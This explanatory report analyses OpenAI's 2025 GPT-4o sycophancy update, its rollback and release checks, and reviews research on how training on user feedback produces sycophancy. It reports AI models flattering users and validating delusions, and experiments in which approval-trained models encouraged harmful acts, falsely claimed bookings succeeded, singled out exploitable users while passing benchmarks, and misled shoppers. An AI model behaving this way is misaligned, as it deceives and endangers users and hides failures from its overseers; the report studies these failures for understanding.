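# User wellbeing and engagement as aims for ChatGPT after the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

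## ChatGPT, sycophancy and what counts as a target

By the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT each week. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Complaints spread within hours, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

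OpenAI has since written in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it wants ChatGPT to help people and then let them get back to their lives. A company can sincerely want that and still train, test and sell its product by other measures. Judging which measures a company uses takes some knowledge of how chat models acquire their behavior and what their makers can observe about users.

### How OpenAI trains a chat model

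In pre-training, the first stage of training, engineers have a neural network repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and correct it a little each time. This produces a base model that can continue almost any document plausibly but does not yet have a consistent way of responding to users. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

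Two further stages turn the base model into something people can talk to, and OpenAI described both in its May explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score called the reward signal, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, which measure whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

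How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals there are. Take two replies to someone who has shown the model a weak business plan, with invented scores. The frank reply gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it; the gushing reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and liking 20%, the frank reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the gushing reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and training will then push the model towards gushing. Nobody has to write an instruction to flatter. (OpenAI's account of the April failure is a story of this general kind, in which a new signal from user ratings helped to weaken an older one.)

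OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. This is quick, and OpenAI made its first repair this way in April, on the Sunday night before the rollback began. But changing the system prompt leaves in place whatever dispositions the model acquired in training.

### What OpenAI can see of its users

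Before a release, OpenAI tests a model on fixed sets of prompts. These offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and more, and OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, as exam marks stand in for learning. Nobody can run a large product without proxies, but when a company optimizes too hard for one, the measurement can keep rising after the thing it stands for has stopped improving.

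OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the candidate model and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies people prefer, and patterns of use.

Those patterns are forms of engagement, which means how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent or visits. One measure of engagement is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people use ChatGPT on Monday and 400 of them open it again on Tuesday, the next-day return rate is 40%. Daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day, can rise while the return rate stays the same if enough new people keep arriving.

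In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to start tracking ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI now cites record weekly and daily user counts in public, for instance in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

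All of these figures are easy to collect because the product generates them as people use it, but they don't show why people use it. Someone may open ChatGPT every evening because it explains organic chemistry well, out of habit, or because they have nobody else to talk to, and the usage log records the same visit in each case. A thumbs-up is narrower still, since it records only what one person thought of one reply when they read it, and people who don't click leave no rating.

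### Sycophancy, harmless and otherwise

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In spring 2025, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential". When another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to user reports in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

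The first reply is silly and harmed nobody, since the person asking was in on the joke. The second endorsed a dangerous decision by someone who may have been losing touch with reality. Yet both meet the test in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026), which counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages what Li and colleagues call epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed correction, leaving a false premise unexamined or expressing more confidence than the evidence allows. The two replies differ in severity, which Li and colleagues grade by how badly a reply distorts the truth and by its possible consequences in the world.

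Warmth alone does not make a reply sycophantic. A reply that took the second user's fear seriously, said so kindly and urged a call to the prescribing doctor would have been warm but not sycophantic. If OpenAI tried to fix sycophancy by making its model cold, it would be targeting the wrong trait.

Researchers define sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, for example, a model might repeat the wrong answer, compliment the user, or do both. Much of what people discuss with a chatbot has no answer that can be checked this way, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, the affirmation of users' actions, perspectives or self-image. It can occur even when the model contradicts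 the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a model that replies that they did what was right for them is rejecting their claim but still affirming them.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who do whatever it takes to make you "short-term happy" regardless of the long-term consequences. This description covers behavior that a test of truthfulness would miss, because a reply can be entirely accurate and still serve the user badly.

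OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy before the April update. The 11 April version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, the assistant should give the same facts however the user phrases a question, and should offer constructive criticism of a user's work, acting as a "firm sounding board" rather than just giving praise. One sample exchange concerns a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply praises the poem and mentions the pattern, while the disapproved reply only praises it.

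### Liking, using, being satisfied, being better off

User wellbeing means how well a person's life goes, including their mood, relationships and control over their own time. Eliminating sycophancy would not guarantee it, because a chatbot that corrects every mistake a user makes could still take up all of their evenings.

A hypothetical student quarrels with a flatmate and talks it over with ChatGPT every night for a month. He gives a thumbs-up to the reply that tells him he was right, which shows that he liked it, and his nightly visits are engagement. Half a year later he is still paying for ChatGPT and says he is glad he had it to talk to, which is long-run satisfaction. But the friendship has ended over something that an apology in the first week would have mended, so he may be worse off without knowing it. In a second version of the month, ChatGPT asks him how the evening looked from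 the flatmate's side. He gives that reply a thumbs-down, closes the app, apologises, and doesn't open ChatGPT again for ten days. The second version of the product does worse on both ratings and engagement, even though it led him to apologise.

There is experimental evidence that an affirming model can make people prefer its replies and want to use it again while making them less willing to repair a relationship, something a thoughtful friend would care about. In one of the studies by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a model that affirmed them or with one that did not. Those who talked to the affirming model came away about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it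 again. The study measured intentions after a single conversation and had no independent judgment of who was at fault, so it does not show that anyone's life went worse.

The link between heavy use and wellbeing is harder to interpret. MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, which describes joint research with OpenAI, reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but that the correlation is not causal. People who are already unhappy may use chatbots more.

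Long-run satisfaction is the easiest of these to mistake for wellbeing. In its first explanation of the April failure, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when it uses feedback. That would be better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often revise their opinion of flattery once they have acted on it. But satisfaction is still what users think of the product, and the student in the example is satisfied. To learn whether people are better off, a company has to ask about their lives (sleep, mood, friends, whether they spend their time as they mean to) and ask again later, preferably with a comparison group. An A/B test already has one, so OpenAI could in principle survey both groups after three months as well as count their visits, although the answers would come slowly and many users would not reply.

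### From a hope to a target

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as a target for model behaviour that it can "train toward" and "evaluate against", and says that its models do not yet fully meet it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to run up to about three months ahead of what the models do. On this account, an unmet aim still counts as a target if it influences the work.

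That standard is fair, and it can apply to a company's behaviour as well as a model's. A target is a stated condition or quantity that steers training, release decisions and measures of success. The rule against sycophancy shows why stating a target is not enough. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the Spec had an entire section against the behaviour OpenAI had just trained and deployed. The current version of the rule was public and two weeks old when OpenAI released the update.

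Wellbeing can guide OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT without ChatGPT lecturing anybody. One might object that a company has no business aiming at its users' wellbeing, because adults disagree about what a good life is and a chatbot that steered 500 million people towards OpenAI's idea of one would be alarming. This objection is strong against a model that overrides what people ask for, but much weaker against a company that checks whether its product is making people lonelier and declines to ship a version that does. OpenAI takes a version of the worry seriously. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that it wants its models to pursue on their own initiative.

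Whether user wellbeing counts as a target depends on six questions, and a company can do well on some but not others. For example, it might carefully measure loneliness among its users and publish the results, but never use them when deciding whether to release a model.

1. Is wellbeing defined? "Helping people thrive" could describe almost any product. A usable definition picks out some aspects of a person's life and says what would count as a decline in them.

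2. Is it measured? Offline evaluations grade replies, and a good reply is at best a proxy for a good effect. Measurement in the full sense follows actual users over time.

3. Does it enter training? It could do so through the example replies in supervised fine-tuning or through a reward signal. For a reward signal, the weight matters too, as the business-plan example showed.

4. Can it block a release? Companies call a test or concern "launch-blocking" if it can stop a model from going out. A test whose results people merely note for next time lacks that power.

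5. Does it prevail over growth when the two conflict? Much of the time they won't, because people return to things that help them. Those cases reveal nothing about priorities. The informative ones are those in which the version that is better for users is also the version they use less, and somebody at OpenAI has to choose.

6. Can outsiders check it? OpenAI holds the usage logs, the training recipe and the release thresholds. Georgetown Law listed some of what a regulator or researcher would want to know about April 2025: which safety metrics OpenAI used, what score an update needed for release, how this one performed, and who approved it.

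## How training on user feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model by testing many small training changes separately, combining them into one candidate model, and then evaluating that candidate. A week after the update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI said that it had included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI did not name the other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

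OpenAI explained how the feedback change could have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but gave no mechanism for the other changes. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This was a reasonable signal to add, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with a reply. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not say how fresher data could have contributed.

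OpenAI had published a much less detailed explanation three days earlier, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. If clicks are misleading because people make them too early, OpenAI needs to collect feedback later. If a new signal diluted an old one, OpenAI could keep the clicks and give them less weight.

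The *New York Times* reporting supports the second diagnosis. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams reviewed what had gone into the update, which employees called HH, and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The reporters were describing OpenAI's own inquiry, so their account isn't independent confirmation.

They also report something that neither explanation covers. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March called GG, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. GG was one of them. A reward signal that first appeared in April can't explain a sycophantic model from March. At most it explains why the April model was so much worse. (It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. In its first explanation OpenAI described thumbs ratings as something it already used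 to shape its models, and in the second it described an additional signal. It did not say how the two fit together.)

OpenAI left out most of what an outsider would need to check the diagnosis. It did not publish the weights before or after the change, or say what the primary signal measures, how many clicks it used or who made them. It also did not report an ablation, in which engineers retrain a model with one ingredient removed to see whether the behaviour goes away. Retraining GPT-4o without the thumbs signal, and then with that signal but without the memory change, could have shown which change caused the sycophancy or whether it took several. OpenAI may have run such tests privately. Its published account is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, who wrote it four days after the rollback began.

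### How a modest change in weights reverses the outcome

In the business-plan example, a change in weights was enough to make the gushing reply win. How large the change must be depends on the scores. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether to send a furious email to their manager. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented too.) The honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58 if the primary reward has 80% of the weight, and the flattering one by 0.70 to 0.60 at equal weights. Writing *w* for the primary reward's share, the replies tie when

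0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 0.625.

Because of this threshold, changes that look fine separately can do harm together. Suppose three changes each take 0.07 off the primary reward's effective share, starting from 0.80. Any one of them leaves it at 0.73 and any two leave it at 0.66, so the honest reply still scores higher. All three bring it down to 0.59, and the flattering reply then scores higher, by about 0.66 to 0.64. An engineer who tested each change separately against the old model would have seen the honest reply score higher each time. Memory and fresher data don't have reward weights, so they would have had to act in some other way, perhaps by helping the model predict what a particular user wants to hear.

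A model doesn't switch from all honesty to all flattery at the threshold. How far it moves depends on how hard training pushes it towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. In the idealised case, training produces

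$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the probability that the model gave reply *y* to prompt *x* before this stage, *r* is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. If a model starts out equally likely to give either reply about the email and β is 10, after training it flatters about 20% of the time with the 80/20 weights and about 73% with equal weights. Raising β to 30 lowers the first figure to roughly 1.5% and raises the second to roughly 95%. If a model almost never flatters before this stage, training has little flattery to amplify.

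### Experiments on learning from approval

Some months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is rewarded for user approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

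Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model began to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the simulated user wanted it to. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

In a further version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave positive feedback to harmful validation. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. A problem like that would barely change averages over all users, and the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

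Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with disappointing results. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, but this improved benchmark scores while doing little to reduce harmful therapy replies. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to discourage people from booking at all.

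Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to be exploitable. They argue that a small minority of real users who behave this way would be enough to produce the same effect, and the 2% result supports this. But OpenAI used clicks as one signal among several, so we can't assume the effect on GPT-4o was equally severe.

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's situation comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the company's chatbot, Meta AI, where users can add a heart to a reply and do so for about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so no reply received a blended score,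 unlike in the email example.

In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the share of replies that received hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight on hearts and 28% with the higher one. Helpfulness and safety both fell on Meta's offline measures, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Han and colleagues thought the lower weight struck a healthy balance. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The reward model for hearts also tended to give lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly to them.

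Han and colleagues varied the weight on user approval while holding the rest of the training setup fixed, and reported what got worse as a result. OpenAI has not done this in public. The study did not measure sycophancy, so it did not reproduce the April failure.

### How strongly people's ratings favour agreement

Ordinary ratings show only a modest preference for agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between replies, and graded how agreeable each reply was. The preferred reply was more often more agreeable than less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of that preference is also healthy, since a model should agree with a user who is right.

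Some of the more specific results are worrying. The Chatbot Arena dataset is the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it records votes by real users on an open website. In that dataset, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The margin was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones, 16.3 points against 7.8. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values using annotators from five countries, the margin for invalid moral claims was slightly negative. So the margin depends a good deal on who gives the ratings and what they think they are judging.

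To explain this, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt themselves are likely to share any misconception it contains, so their ratings should reward agreement more than independent judges' ratings would. In ChatGPT, the person rating a response normally wrote the prompt. The contrast between the datasets fits the conjecture, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it.

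Even a bias that affects a minority of prompts can matter, because training reinforces the replies that score highest. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, sometimes as a tentative "I think the answer is X". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

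They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This stronger optimization made the replies more truthful on most questions, but someone looking at the overall average could miss the questions where it made them less truthful.

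Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give some support to OpenAI's remark about memory. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different user also raised it, while long, impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly. The users were synthetic, and a prepared profile differs from ChatGPT's memory, but personal context seems to make models more likely to agree even without further training.

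### Where the tendency comes from

OpenAI said that its primary reward had been limiting sycophancy, which implies that GPT-4o already tended to be sycophantic. Research on open models, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training, suggests that it probably did.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three language models after each major stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The fine-tuning data also contained the material that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy, much of it built around invented personas. Yang and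 colleagues conclude that developers who choose the training data may bear more of the responsibility for sycophancy than users and their preferences.

The researchers acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from those models. The researchers' own models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of them were trained on live clicks.

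Yao, Parihar and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they treated two behaviours as one (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). The team tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, measuring both how far a suggestion moved the model's probabilities and whether its answer changed. An answer changes only if the suggestion is strong enough to erase the original answer's lead, so a more confident model can change its answers less often while being just as easy to influence.

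Straight out of pre-training, every model deferred to claims in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"). The pre-trained models mostly did not abandon an answer when the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), but every version with further training did so more often than the pre-trained model it was built from.

This doesn't reconcile all the findings. When Yang and colleagues tested whether models give way under pressure, the pre-trained models did so in more than half of cases, and fine-tuning reduced the rate. Their test used free-form answers and four escalating rebuttals, the strongest with citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, and models may respond to these differently.

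Neither study contradicts OpenAI's diagnosis, because neither tested what happens when a developer adds a reward from user clicks to a finished training recipe. But they suggest that weakening the existing check on sycophancy mattered at least as much as adding the new reward. If fine-tuning already inclines a model to agree, a developer can make it sycophantic just by weakening whatever was correcting that tendency. This would help explain why GG was too agreeable before the April update. It would also mean that removing the thumbs signal could only return ChatGPT to its earlier level of sycophancy.

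### Penalties, and feedback that arrives later

One remedy keeps user feedback but subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses something false. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the email example with equal weights, this penalty is 0.10, equal to the flattering reply's lead. Endorsements of false claims are hard to detect because they are often implicit or made through selective emphasis, and a model under training will exploit the detector's mistakes.

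Automated judges can also introduce the bias they are supposed to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose grading criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained using criteria that played those values down.

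As a remedy, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is harder than it sounds, and OpenAI did not say how it would do it.

Users can give a response a thumbs-up within seconds, but it may take them months to learn whether advice about a job or a marriage was good. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would often have replaced a model before users could tell whether that model's advice was good.

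OpenAI would also have to link the verdict to particular replies, and the hypothetical student who quarrelled with his flatmate would have read hundreds of them. If he says in the autumn that he regrets how things went, OpenAI would not know which reply to mark down. It could mark them all down equally and hope that the differences between them emerge over millions of users, but this would give very little information about any single reply.

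Han and colleagues report that signals of this sort, including whether users come back, are much harder to model than hearts. They chose hearts partly because hearts predict return visits, which measure long-term use rather than long-term satisfaction. A 10-point rise in the share of hearts on a person's first day went with 8% higher odds that they were still active in their second week.

The last requirement is that people give their ratings once they know how things turned out, and experiments on this are encouraging. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice on the spot is rating the outcome they expect, and the advice itself has shaped that expectation. A model can therefore raise its rating by improving the outcome or by making the user more optimistic, and the second is often easier. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation,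 a language model simulates what happens after the user acts, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the advice made the user feel, so false optimism doesn't raise the model's rating.

In one experiment, a language model acted as a shopping assistant that could see every product's features, and another played customers who could not. Training the assistant on immediate ratings raised customer satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to customers to below zero. In one case, the assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products qualified when none did.

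Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use assistants trained each way. Each person rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
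| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants look equally good on the first row alone. The benefit of training on hindsight also carried over to other tasks, though only slightly for sycophancy. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight scored 0.667.

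A simulator can handle the shop easily, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact it can supply at once. For the student's quarrel, it would have to predict how two people will treat each other over several months, and Liang and colleagues concede that long chains of cause and effect will need a more adaptive method than theirs. Asking the student would not settle the matter either, because he never saw what would have happened if he had apologised in the first week.

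## Why OpenAI released the update, and how its release checks changed

OpenAI says it checks new versions of ChatGPT's default model in four ways: offline evaluations, spot checks by its own experts, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. In April 2025, only the experts noticed anything wrong with the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI released it anyway.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The version later called HH stood out. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs. Several of the most telling details about HH come from people the article doesn't name.

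### What each check found

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that HH's offline evaluations "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations in the release process tracked it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of that process.

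A test for sycophancy was not hard to devise. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed one in 2022, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI was still working on its own.

For the spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the new model and judge whether it behaves as the Spec intends. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The same team had helped make ChatGPT warmer over the years, turning it from a prudent robot into something more like a friend.

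The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing, that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style, and that some said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three unnamed employees, report that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem in Slack but never recorded it as a test finding. It still matters which account is closer to what the decision-makers heard, because overruling a correct diagnosis is a much bigger mistake than overruling a vague unease.

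The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. With HH, the user usually meant no harm and was the person at risk. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It was extending its tests to hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

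Some critics blamed the failure on haste. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the safety report, and that two weeks before the update the *Financial Times* reported substantial cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. Neither fact concerns HH directly. Running the existing tests for longer would not have revealed the sycophancy, because none of them measured it, though OpenAI might have finished its sycophancy evaluation sooner if it had been less hurried.

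Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in the A/B tests, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't mention whether users came back daily.

These tests had little chance of catching the problem, because OpenAI counted the same kind of clicks in the A/B test that it had rewarded in training. A good result mainly confirmed that the training had increased those clicks. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn hearts, their offline measures at least showed the downsides. OpenAI had no offline measure that would have shown HH's downsides.

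### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of positive signals from users, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI had some reason to release the update. A few specialists disliked the model, but a much larger group of ordinary users preferred it, and specialists' tastes can differ from the public's. A company that stopped an update over every vague misgiving would release very few.

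But the good results were not evidence against what the testers had noticed, though OpenAI treated the A/B win as a reason to worry less. The offline tests didn't cover sycophancy, and a sycophantic model would probably win an A/B test. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the testers' unease justified a 30% suspicion that HH was sycophantic, and that a sycophantic candidate wins an A/B test 80% of the time and an ordinary one 50% of the time. After the win, the suspicion should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%.

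How much the return rate influenced the decision is less certain. The claim that HH did well on daily return comes from the four unnamed employees, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that "performance metrics won out over vibes". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of their investigation, goes further and says management approved the release to prioritise engagement metrics. The original article doesn't establish that motive. A product team may value return rates because it thinks people return to useful things, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong explained the company's interest in them. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters name who made the decision, although Turley was overseeing the update.

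### The rollback, and the version it restored

OpenAI took five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes it. Altman writes on X that the update improved "both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback. By Sunday it is clear that the model is not behaving as intended. |
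| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts the full rollback, and the ChatGPT teams meet in an improvised war room. |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete after about 24 hours. OpenAI publishes its first explanation. |

That was a quick repair for a product of this size, but it restored GG, the March version, which Altman's remark about the last couple of updates also covered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. To keep those gains, it accepted a milder case of the sycophancy for which it had just withdrawn HH.

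OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH. OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It published no sycophancy score for either version in its account of the failure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

OpenAI had received warnings about GPT-4o before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman passed them on, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this alerted the company to the new behaviour. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. HH's flattery was conspicuous enough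 that vocal users complained within hours. GG had been in service for about a month without forcing a rollback, and user complaints may be less likely to expose a model whose flattery is less obvious.

### The promises of 2 May

OpenAI responded with a set of commitments:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems of hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking one. It would do so on the strength of proxy measures or qualitative judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
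- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- In some cases it would run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model and give feedback before launch.
- It would give spot checks more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

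The last of these is the best documented publicly. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. When it later made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that the model was too formal, it told users and gave examples of the new style, such as "Good question" and "Great start". According to the notice, quoted in the OpenAI community forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

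By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing a system card for an update within a model series. That card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, that replaced the previous default in ChatGPT. It compares them with earlier versions, including two interim updates from May and June, and discloses several scores that got worse. No comparable document was publicly available in April 2025.

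There is less evidence of the alpha phase. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) doesn't mention one, and neither do the safety sections of the 2026 cards for ChatGPT's default models. OpenAI released four optional personalities with GPT-5 as a "research preview", but offered them to all users at once. OpenAI promised an alpha only "in some cases", so it may not have broken the promise.

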